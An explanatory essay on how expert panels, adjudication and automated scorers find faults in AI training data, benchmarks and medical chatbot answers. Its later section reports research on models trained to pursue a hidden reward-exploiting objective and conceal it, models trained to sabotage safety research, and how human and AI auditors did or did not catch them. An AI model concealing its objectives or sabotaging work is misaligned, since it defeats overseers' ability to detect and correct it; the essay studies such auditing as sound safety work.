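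Experts with different jobs may still miss the same errors. An oncologist and a pharmacist who learned from the same outdated guideline may both overlook a wrong answer, just as language models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical paper about the people who judge AI outputs for training, Coyne (2026) distinguishes a diverse group, which contains a wide range of relevant differences, from a representative one, which roughly matches the make-up of the population. Coyne argues that diversity matters more for identifying harms, because often only people in a particular situation can anticipate how something will harm them. A disabled panellist, for instance, may notice a harm that nobody else on the panel has had to think about. A representative panel could easily leave such people out. If a group makes up 2% of users, a random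 panel of twelve has about a 22% chance of including at least one of its members.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

This arithmetic assumes that a failure is a fact an expert either finds or misses. But two experts can notice the same things in a response and still disagree about whether it is a failure.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health prompts. Four language models had each written 90 of the responses. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, two for potential harm and six for qualities such as empathy and correctness. They first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales, practising on examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated every response alone, without knowing which model had written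 it.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or random error. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers often call anything below 0.40 poor. Across the eight scales, the values ranged from 0.087, for whether a response made the limits of an AI clear, to 0.295, for active listening. Even the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings had a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the scale.

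In Jafari and colleagues' detailed results, raters disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points between raters. The average was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, which was the lowest. Jafari and colleagues instead emphasise that suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, produced the greatest disagreement. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, but it was only 0.137 points.

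Intraclass correlation can be low even when raters give fairly similar scores. This happens when most of the responses are about equally good, because there is little real variation for the raters to detect. The average deviation of about half a point suggests that this may be part of the reason the correlation is low here.

The psychiatrists did disagree widely, however, when scoring responses on the limits of an AI. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, Rater C explained that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both understood the scale but applied different standards, so an average score of 3 would match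 neither rater's judgment.

The interviews also showed broader differences between the raters. Rater A looked first at whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat and not try again. Rater C wanted responses to account for the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues consider all three to be legitimate clinical approaches.

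The paper's account of C's approach is less reliable on potential harm. It treats C's high harm scores (about 4.7 on average) as a sign that C saw more danger than the others, but it also states that 5 is the best score on every scale, which would mean that C saw less.

The study also raises a doubt about the health-assistant protocol, which asks panellists to rate severity and plausibility separately. The psychiatrists rated the severity and likelihood of harm on separate scales, but the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91. They seem to have formed one overall impression of risk and used it for both. The company might get more distinct ratings by asking panellists to give a reason for each one.

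The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it can show that such disagreement happens but not how common it is. Each psychiatrist rated each response once, so some of the disagreement may come from psychiatrists whose own scores vary from day to day. Unlike participants in a Delphi study, the psychiatrists received no feedback on each other's scores or reasons after the opening session, so the results can't show what feedback rounds would have changed.

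Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped. In adjudication, experts who disagree about a label review the case again until they settle it or record the disagreement. The researchers argue that more discussion might produce conformity, that one psychiatrist would have to give up a clinical philosophy, and that there may be no correct answer to discover. They didn't test this, and some of the disagreements look easier to resolve than others. B pointed out that raters had to imagine who was receiving each response and might imagine different people. A facilitator could fix that by describing the user. A and C might well still disagree about reminders after any number of rounds, but they would at least learn each other's standards.

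### When disagreement is an error

Coyne's paper describes three roles people can have when they judge AI outputs. These roles help in deciding which disagreements to resolve and which to keep.

- Extension. They stand in for the developer, who has no time to judge every case. They should answer as the developer would, and the developer can overrule them.
- Evidence. They know something that the developer doesn't. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or it may be what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive.
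- Authority. They have some right to decide, because they represent the people whom the decision affects. The developer should follow their decision even if it disagrees.

Coyne drew these distinctions for training data, not Delphi panels, but they also apply to the questions a company might ask about a health assistant.

| Question | Role of the panellists | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
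| Does this reply follow the company's policy on naming medicines? | Extension | Somebody has misread the policy, or it is unclear |
| Could paracetamol have lowered this temperature reading? | Evidence about a fact | Somebody is wrong, and the company should check |
| Would patients find this reply dismissive? | Evidence about people's views | Patients may differ, and the split is part of the answer |
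| Should the assistant discuss assisted dying? | Authority | People have different values, and the company needs a fair way to decide |

Agreement between panellists is a reasonable check on their answers to the first two questions. Coyne thinks developers should avoid using this check for the other two, because there is no reason to expect a varied group of people to agree on them.

Even on questions of fact, agreement is a good check only after everyone has seen the relevant evidence. Suppose each of eleven independent experts has a 20% chance of noticing a failure. The chance that at least one of them notices it is about 91%, but the chance that most of them do is only about 1%. A majority vote on the first-round reports would therefore almost always miss the failure, even when at least one expert had reported it. A vote makes more sense in a later round, after the facilitator has described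 the failure to everyone.

Companies can also recruit for the wrong role. Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The researchers said they were training it to follow their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them. That makes sense if the annotators' job is to copy the researchers' judgement. But a company that chose a failure panel this way would tend to reject the people most likely to notice what its own staff had missed.

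Sorting questions by role isn't always easy, and Coyne offers no experiment showing that it produces better models. Whether a response is "harmful" could be a question about company policy, a medical fact, public opinion or a moral choice. A company could also abuse the distinction by dismissing an inconvenient report as a difference in values. One safeguard is to ask the panellists what evidence would change their minds. If they can name some, at least part of the dispute is factual, and the company can look for it.

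The psychiatrists' dispute about reminders probably involves both facts and values. Researchers could study whether frequent reminders make people rely less on a chatbot, or drive away people who have no other support. How to weigh the harm of overreliance against the harm of losing that support is partly a matter of values. On Coyne's account, three psychiatrists have no authority to settle that, because they don't represent the people who use these systems. The company could consult a representative group or decide for itself, but if it decides for itself, it shouldn't tell the public that the experts made the decision.

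Jafari and colleagues suggest that companies keep experts' conflicting ratings instead of averaging them. A company would ask experts to state their clinical approach before they start, then store each rating with the approach behind it. Jafari and colleagues also suggest having a person review the cases that divide experts most when the system is in use. Companies with varied panels may need such reviews often, because the paper says that adding patients, carers and community health workers would probably increase disagreement.

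## What has expert review found in AI data?

There seems to be no published study that counts the faults a full Delphi panel found when searching an AI dataset. The closest evidence comes from adjudication, which medical researchers have long used to settle labels for AI systems. Jafari and colleagues, however, doubted that it would have helped their psychiatrists. Adjudicators, like Delphi panellists, usually judge each case alone before they see other people's reasons, and can then change their minds. But they often meet face to face and normally have to settle on one label.

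### What a majority vote missed in retinal photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-point scale, from no disease to the most advanced stage. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs separately. They then discussed each photograph they disagreed on until all three accepted one grade.

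The discussion overturned the majority's grade for 113 photographs, and the new grade was more severe for 97 of them. By the final grades, 210 photographs showed at least moderate disease. Each specialist working alone had recognised between 74% and 82% of these. A majority vote would have recognised 88% and missed 25. For 22 of those 25, the majority had seen no disease, so at most one of the three specialists had noticed any. These were probably cases where one specialist reported disease and the other two agreed after hearing the reasons, whereas a vote would have discarded the report.

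The study treats the specialists' final grades as the truth when it measures their first ones, which weakens the evidence. If one specialist talked the other two into a mistake, the study would count this as a success for discussion. The panel also had no reason to discuss a photograph in which all three had missed the disease.

Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus 193 times. A retina specialist reviewed each difference and recorded the likely reason.

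| Reason for the difference | Majority's grade too low | Majority's grade too high |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 63 | 6 |
| Confused a mark on the image with disease, or the reverse | 6 | 33 |
| Confused a microaneurysm with a haemorrhage | 16 | 14 |
| Misjudged how extensive the damage was | 9 | 17 |
| Disagreed over whether a haemorrhage was present | 15 | 4 |
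| Other | 5 | 5 |

The majority mostly missed small, faint lesions. Marks on the image cause a different problem. A dust spot on a lens can look like a microaneurysm in every photograph the camera takes, so the same error can recur across many labels, and a model trained on them could learn to treat dust as disease.

Krause and colleagues also found that the choice of labels affected how good a model appeared to be. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which reflects how well a model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). For detecting mild or worse disease, sharper input images improved the model by less than 1% when it was scored against the majority's labels, but raised its score from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated labels. A developer with only the majority's labels might have concluded that sharper images weren't worth the extra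 computation. For moderate or worse disease, however, the original model gained more from sharper images on the majority's labels (0.026) than on the adjudicated ones (0.018).

Krause and colleagues adjudicated 3,737 photographs, equal to about 0.22% of the training images, and used them to choose settings such as image resolution. They left the labels on the 1.6 million training images unchanged. The resulting model graded about as well as an individual ophthalmologist, and they credit the small adjudicated set with much of the improvement. But the model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design than its predecessor, so the study can't show how much the better labels contributed.

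### Adjudication in written rounds

Two years later, researchers moved the discussion online, which brought it closer to the Delphi method. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, gave the same 499 photographs to five panels of three retina specialists. One panel met in person. In the other four, the specialists worked remotely and at different times, passing each disputed photograph from one to the next until they agreed. Two of the remote panels also had a form with questions about specific features of the eye.

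The remote panels' grades closely matched those of the panel that met. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement while allowing for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.921 to 0.963. The panels with the form needed fewer rounds. Experts apparently don't need to meet to settle labels of this kind. But agreement between panels doesn't prove the grades are accurate, since the panels may make the same mistakes.

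In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), three specialists labelled 499 images independently and agreed on 329. They then took turns reviewing each of the other 170, adding their reasons to a text thread and revising their labels if they chose. Review of each image stopped when all three agreed or after 15 reviews, five per person. Like a Delphi study, this process uses written reasons and repeated answers, but panellists take turns instead of answering at the same time, and the aim is unanimity.

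The researchers then tested whether the written reasons helped other people. Ten less specialised eye-care professionals labelled 36 difficult images and learned which of their answers were wrong. Some also read the specialists' discussions of those images. These readers understood the correct diagnoses better, and on 36 new images their average accuracy improved significantly for only one of the four diseases tested. This is modest evidence from a small study, but it supports Rowe and Wright's finding that sharing reasons helps more than sharing averages.

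### When a model points to the faulty labels

In more recent studies, a model often chooses the cases and experts decide which answer is right. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) compares the labels in CT-RATE, a large collection of chest scans, with labels from GPT-5.4. Radiologists reviewed 200 disagreements. In the 100 about swollen lymph nodes, they chose GPT-5.4's label in 91 and the dataset's in 8. In the 100 about other findings, they chose GPT-5.4's label in 72 and the dataset's in 25. They accepted both labels in the remaining four cases.

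*RadOnc-GPT* (2025) reports a similar exercise for a system that reads cancer patients' records and labels what happened after treatment. The system disagreed with the existing labels in 48 of 395 cases. Experts judged the existing label wrong in 30 of these and the system wrong in 13, and couldn't decide about the other 5. Correcting the labels raised the system's measured accuracy from 87.8% to 95.4%.

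The faults in these two datasets were real, but a model found them, so they aren't examples of experts finding what software had missed. The method also biases the results in the model's favor. It reviews only the cases where the model and the label disagree, all of which already count as mistakes by the model, so the review can only raise the model's score. Cases where the model and the label are wrong in the same way are not reviewed.

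Experts can avoid this by choosing cases without the model's help. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts each checked 120 images from each of two widely used chest X-ray datasets, with 20 images for each of six labels. Each expert agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in either dataset. On about a fifth of the images, one expert accepted the label and the other rejected it. In most of these disagreements, the expert who rejected the label saw no disease or couldn't make it out. Poor image quality may explain some of the rejections, so a rejected label isn't necessarily an error.

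### When the new labels are uncertain too

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much results can depend on which experts supply the labels. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI system. Measured against the public dataset's labels, the system raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%.

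The system had learned from other X-rays and labels in the same dataset, so it may have picked up the dataset's mistakes. A student who trusted it would then get credit for repeating them. To check the labels, the researchers had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the X-rays separately, without seeing the old labels or the AI's answers. The three then met to discuss images on which they hadn't all given a clear positive or a clear negative. Another trainee ran the meeting, much as a facilitator would.

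The panel found disease in five of the 25 X-rays labeled healthy in the dataset, and moved 23 of the 50 into a doubtful category. On the remaining 27, the AI raised the students' accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, an increase that could have been due to chance. The original benefit had come mainly from the doubtful images.

Baltay and colleagues are careful not to claim that the panel exposed errors in the dataset. The panel's grades were more severe overall than the dataset's, so the panel may simply have had a different threshold. Before the meeting, its members agreed only weakly about which X-rays showed disease (a kappa of 0.381). Some images with identical sets of initial grades received different final grades. The study shows that a conclusion about an AI system can depend on who wrote the labels, though it can't establish whose labels are right.

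### Errors in medical chatbots' answers

An error in a long chatbot answer can be harder for experts to find than a wrong label on a photograph, because it may be a single phrase among many correct ones. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected real chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections and divided them into short sections. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers marked the sections that contained errors. GPT-5 did the same as a model judge.

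The researchers then sent 834 sections for adjudication. The first readers had disagreed about 402 of these, and only the model judge had flagged another 389. Another 35 came from answers that should have contained a planted error but that nobody had flagged. People had unanimously flagged the last 8, but the judge had passed them. Medical experts reviewed each section, read the comments from the people or model that had flagged it, and could then revise their verdict. This resembles a Delphi panellist's second round, except that the first readers could not respond.

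The experts found errors in 703 of the 834 sections. The published totals imply that at least 327 of these were sections that only the model judge had flagged, and at least 138 were sections that one or more people had flagged and the judge had passed. So each missed errors that the other caught, and people missed more than the judge did.

These numbers are weak evidence of error rates in ordinary answers, because Cecil and Freedman chose sections already suspected of containing errors. The adjudicators also read comments alleging an error, which may have made them more likely to find one. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because both nearly always said there was an error. After allowing for chance, their agreement was close to zero. A separate group of fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, disagreed with the medical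 experts on about 27% of the sections.

Model judges sometimes miss few errors. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, three radiologists and a senior arbitrator decided whether 1,200 chatbot answers were accurate. A model judge gave full marks to only two answers that the panel considered inaccurate. Those two were 0.17% of all the answers, but the judge could have missed a much larger share of the inaccurate ones if few answers were inaccurate. The judge was more often too strict, marking 102 of the panel's accepted answers as ambiguous.

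Some dangerous answers are easy to miss because the model doesn't give them every time. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 54 difficult emergency cases, three times each. Two emergency physicians scored the 972 answers without knowing which model had written them. They found 44 dangerous answers from 34 combinations of case and model. In 31 of these combinations, the model gave a dangerous answer in only one or two of its three attempts. Someone who read one random attempt from each of the 31 would have found a dangerous answer in about 38% of them, on average.

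The physicians worked independently but received no feedback, and Liu and colleagues averaged their scores. An answer counted as dangerous if its average was 2 or lower on any of three five-point scales. If one physician scored an answer 2 and the other scored it 3, the average of 2.5 was too high to count as dangerous. Averaging is therefore another way to lose a problem that only one reviewer reported. A second round would have let the physicians compare reasons before their scores were averaged.

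### Faults in benchmarks that experts had checked

A review panel can act on problems that only one reviewer reports and still miss many faults. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark used in METR's study of software maintainers, is an example. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark. Three developers separately checked each task for problems, including unclear descriptions and tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings, so one developer's serious objection was enough to exclude a task. The final benchmark had 500 tasks.

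In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. All of these had passed a screening designed to be cautious.

The developers in 2024 had no feedback rounds, so we don't know whether a Delphi panel would have caught more. Their screening rule could only help if at least one of the three noticed the fault, which can be harder when reading a test than when seeing it reject a working solution. By 2026, models had produced many attempted solutions, and OpenAI could use their repeated failures to decide which tasks to inspect. The audit therefore supports combining automated results with close inspection, rather than expert review alone. The faults are probably less common in the other 362 tasks, because a model can pass a task only if its tests accept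 at least one solution.

Benchmarks written by experts can also contain such faults. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When a benchmark has this many errors, a low score may be due as much to faulty questions as to the model's limitations.

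### Disabled people as experts

In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), Microsoft researchers asked disabled people how AI systems had failed them. This was a more open question than in SWE-bench Verified, whose developers knew which faults they wanted to exclude. The company recruited more than 100 participants through an employee network for five online workshops. Red teamers also tried to provoke harmful answers from several models. Workshop participants recognised many of the same problems from their own use of AI and added others.

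The researchers and disabled contributors then turned these problems into twelve categories of harm over five working sessions. The categories include dangerous physical advice, stereotyping, pity, and answers that get worse when a user mentions a disability. Dangerous advice includes telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is cooked. Another category covers answers that reinforce a mental health problem. In one example, a user who was afraid to leave the house asked for a list of everything that could go wrong outside, and the model supplied one.

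This resembles the open round of a Delphi study, and it produced a list of failures. But the discussions were live, and the contributors didn't rate the list in anonymous rounds. The researchers also left out any proposed harm that the contributors didn't recognise as meaningful. This kept the list relevant to the people it was about, though it could also have excluded harms to people with rare disabilities whom none of the contributors represented.

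To test the categories, Kim and colleagues wrote 175 prompts and gave each to three models. Just under half of the prompts were ordinary questions, and the rest were written to provoke harm. Four people with experience of disability labelled the 525 answers, with two labelling each one. The two labellers disagreed on 143 answers, and a fifth person, an experienced red teamer, settled those cases.

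After this adjudication, 124 answers (23.6%) counted as harmful. Only 67 of them had been labelled harmful by both original reviewers. The other 57 (46%) came from cases in which only one reviewer saw harm, so a rule that required both to agree would have discarded them. However, the fifth person also judged 86 of the disputed answers safe, and one person's decision isn't a strong test of who was right. Reviewers agreed least about pity, where their labels matched barely more often than chance.

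Even the ordinary questions produced harmful answers 13.9% of the time. Stereotyping was the most common harm. Harm rates were higher for prompts about vision (37.3%) than for prompts about neurodiversity and learning (17.5%). Each reviewer tended to rate harm highest for prompts in categories close to their own experience. This supports recruiting people with several kinds of disability, but it also means that four different reviewers might have produced different rates.

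Kim and colleagues argue that ordinary safety tests miss most of these harms because those tests check for things like slurs and threats. They cite earlier research in which models underestimated harm compared with disabled raters. That research makes the argument plausible, but the harm rates alone can't confirm it because they don't show how an automated scorer would have marked the same answers.

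### Labels that change when the question is repeated

One person can give different answers to essentially the same question, just as two people can. This matters for training as well as testing, because reward models learn from people's ratings.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of these ratings don't reflect a real preference. People often answer survey questions to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and may give an almost random answer if asked again months later. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so its wording can change their answer. Psychologists have found, for example, that people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

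The researchers analysed two existing collections of human ratings to see how much inconsistency affects AI data. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A model trained on all the ratings would therefore have learned a different standard for harm from one trained only on the consistent raters' ratings.

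The 18.6% comes from removing people, not from rewriting questions, so it doesn't measure how much wording alone matters. Some verdicts may also have changed because fewer ratings remained. A consistent rater also isn't necessarily a good one. Ghafouri and colleagues note that if one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both can be consistent while measuring different things, much as the psychiatrists did when they scored reminders about the limits of AI.

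Panellists in a Delphi study answer the same questions more than once, but a rating that changes after feedback doesn't show whether the panellist ever had a firm view. A facilitator could check by repeating a few questions in different words before anyone sees the feedback. If a panellist's ratings already vary at that stage, a later shift toward the group's ratings is weak evidence that the group persuaded her.

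## How do expert rounds compare with automated testing?

No published trial seems to compare a full Delphi panel with automated evaluation on the same AI data. Researchers have compared software with people working alone or in ordinary teams, and each side found failures the other missed. Once someone has described a failure, software is much better at measuring how often it happens and checking that it stays fixed, provided its scorer can detect it.

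### Looking for a planted failure

Discovery is easiest to measure when researchers plant the failure themselves, because they know what there is to find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such a test as a game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even if this made its answers worse for users. They invented 52 scoring errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, taught the model about them, and trained it to hide its objective. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model.

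| Team | What the team could use | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, without one kind of tool for inspecting the model's internals | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No | More than 70 |

The successful teams all found the documents from which the model had learned about the scoring errors. These were about 450 of the 4.5 million pretraining items the teams received, or 0.01%. Team 4 had no training data and identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours, although it spent the most time. A panel that reads only transcripts is in much the same position, so a company looking for faults in its training data should let the panel search the data.

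The game is weak evidence about how often people succeed. Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and the teams differed in size and skill. The documents also stated the scoring errors outright, which real training data rarely would. The participants worked in ordinary teams, without anonymous rounds or controlled feedback.

Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search the data and inspect the model's internals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

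That is a large gain, but four independent attempts would be enough to produce it. If each has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 43%. Since Anthropic ran many agents, either the agents tended to fail in the same way or the combining step lost some of the right answers. The researchers had also developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

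Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for any worrying behaviour, without being told which one to find. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, so software can discover failures that nobody has listed for it. But it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

### People and newer models on the same faults

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. People and AI models looked for the same 33 acts of sabotage in records of research work, and each audit received a score for how fully it identified the sabotage. Each AI model used two auditing procedures, and the researchers combined the results by taking the best grade for each act.

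| Auditor | Average score alone | Score when combined |
|---|---|---|
| People, two audits | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| People, all three to six audits | 21.9% | 47.0% |
| OpenAI's Sol, two procedures | 31.8% | 40.9% |
| OpenAI's Astra, two procedures | 32.6% | 42.4% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, two procedures | 37.1% | 45.5% |

A single AI audit did better than a single human one, but all the human audits together did slightly better than any one model's two procedures. The human auditors had some advantages that the AI auditors lacked. They could read AI-written audits and run experiments, and after each audit they learned what the sabotage had been.

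Combining the audits is much like merging a panel's answers after the open round. It more than doubled the human score without any feedback between auditors, so it is good evidence for the first round of a Delphi study but not for the later ones. The gain was also smaller than if the auditors had missed things independently. Two independent auditors who each find 21.9% would together find about 39%, not 33.9%, though the comparison is rough because the scores include partial credit.

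Sol fully identified two acts of sabotage that no human had identified even partially, and humans fully identified one that none of the AI auditors under evaluation had. Across all the reports combined, 13 of the 33 acts were not fully identified, including five of the 17 major ones.

### Evidence lost in the averages

People can also help by reviewing evidence that software has already collected. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts of the models' behaviour, scored them and wrote a report on each model. Bowman, who didn't know which models were saboteurs, then had two hours to judge all five.

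Bowman classified every model correctly. The agent's reports and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but its summaries of thousands of transcripts lost this evidence because the harmless models sometimes behaved oddly too. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

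The software lost these warnings just as a panel's median can hide a lone report. A company can reduce the problem by showing people the worst individual transcripts as well as the averages.

The test involved one auditor and five models, and the saboteurs weren't trying to avoid detection. It was also unusually hard for the agent because the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released model. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if it had compared the saboteurs with the released model instead.

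### Tests that leave out whole groups of failures

Automated testing usually works better than manual testing when the goal is clear from the start. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated attempts succeeded more often than manual ones on most challenges that were tried both ways. Automation was strongest on challenges that required systematic exploration or pattern matching. People sometimes did better when a challenge required creative reasoning or a new approach.

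*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that automation does better than people on such benchmarks but argues that this doesn't settle whether it can replace them, because whoever builds a benchmark decides in advance which harms, attacks and situations to include. The paper uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test was written for and the people who will use the system, and compares it to the exclusion of women from clinical trials. It recommends separate measures of how efficiently a tester searches and how much of the real population the test covers. The paper supports its case with argument rather than an experiment. Its argument also applies to expert panels, since twelve experts who all treat adults may find failures very efficiently and still miss everything that affects children.

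Studying user complaints is one way to widen coverage. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 and had a language model pick out 575,000 about harms from AI. The model summarised each post, extracted the problems it described and merged similar ones. It then sorted the 20,000 most common problems into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

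Rowe and colleagues compared their taxonomy with an expert-made one from MIT. Theirs fully covered 13 of MIT's 24 kinds of risk, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. It also included harms missing from MIT's, such as unfair pay algorithms for gig workers and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

The pipeline is less suited to rare failures because it ranks problems by how many posts mention them. Rowe and colleagues found posts about the risks their taxonomy had missed, but there were too few to form a category, so the pipeline had in effect discarded them for lack of agreement, as a consensus rule does. A post is also only a claim that something went wrong, and an investigator may be unable to find the conversation it describes.

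The filter was less accurate than its headline figures suggest. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Their figures imply that about 15 of the accepted posts didn't describe an AI harm and that one of the rejected posts did. They report that the filter caught 97% of relevant posts, but this comes from the evenly split sample. The full collection had about nine times as many rejected posts as accepted ones. If one in 50 of those rejected posts was relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught only about 80% of the total. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on a single post in the sample.

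### Recognising a failure

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much eight scorers that researchers commonly use differ on the same outputs. The outputs came from two older models, after attempts to provoke harmful answers. One of the paper's researchers also labelled 1,040 of the outputs by hand and judged 48 harmful. The paper gives full counts for four of the scorers.

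| Scorer | Harmful outputs recognised (of 48) | Harmless outputs wrongly flagged (of 992) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta | 45 | 20 |
| A search for phrases that signal refusal | 41 | 27 |
| The classifier from HarmBench, a safety benchmark | 27 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 13 | 45 |

The choice of scorer also affected which model looked safer. Human labelers judged similar shares of the two models' answers harmful, 4.2% for the first and 5.0% for the second. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's tool flagged 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the difference found with OpenAI's tool remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

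Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. Of the 76 papers on red teaming that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful outputs it missed were responses to requests for misinformation. Other disagreements look like mistakes, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb.

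The human labels aren't a perfect standard either, since they came from one person. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can program can judge whether code would work, but may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country. This is a good reason to use experts from several fields.

Raw agreement between a model judge and an expert can mislead when failures are rare. A scorer that passed all 1,040 outputs would match the human labels 95% of the time while missing every harmful output. OpenAI's tool matched them 92% of the time but identified only about a quarter of the harmful outputs. Across the eight scorers, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI's tool to 0.81 for a model judge with written criteria.

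Average agreement can also hide weak areas. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that extracted facts about patients' circumstances, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. A company that looked only at the overall figure might use the model for a category in which it disagreed with annotators about two times in five.

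The experts' agreement with each other matters too. Rowe and colleagues had two researchers separately check whether the language model had put 60 posts in the right categories. The researchers gave the same verdict on 71.7% of the posts. After settling their differences, they judged 89.2% of the model's labels correct. The first figure counts posts and the second counts labels, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model was better than the researchers. The researchers had also seen the model's labels first, which may have made them more lenient.

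When experts apply different standards, as Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists did, a model judge wouldn't get better at spotting danger by matching their average score more closely.

Experts can at least use disagreement between scorers to choose which outputs to read first. All eight of Wan and colleagues' scorers agreed on 928 of the 1,040 outputs. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. An expert could have found 81% of the harmful outputs by reading only those 112, or 11% of the total, but finding the other nine would have meant reading outputs on which the scorers agreed.

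### Estimating how often a failure happens

Estimating a rare failure's frequency from a small test requires more information than whether each output was good or bad. Jones and colleagues use each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the failure. They estimate it by running the prompt many times or, when the failure is a specific answer, by calculating how likely the model is to write that answer.

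Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those. It converts each probability p to a score:

−log(−log p)

In this hypothetical example, a developer has tested 1,000 prompts and wants to know what would happen with more. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise by roughly the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the number of prompts the developer expects in use.

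| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |

If the developer had run each of the 1,000 prompts only once, the test would probably have shown no failures, since even the worst prompt fails one time in a hundred. According to the forecast, the worst of 100,000 prompts would fail about one time in three.

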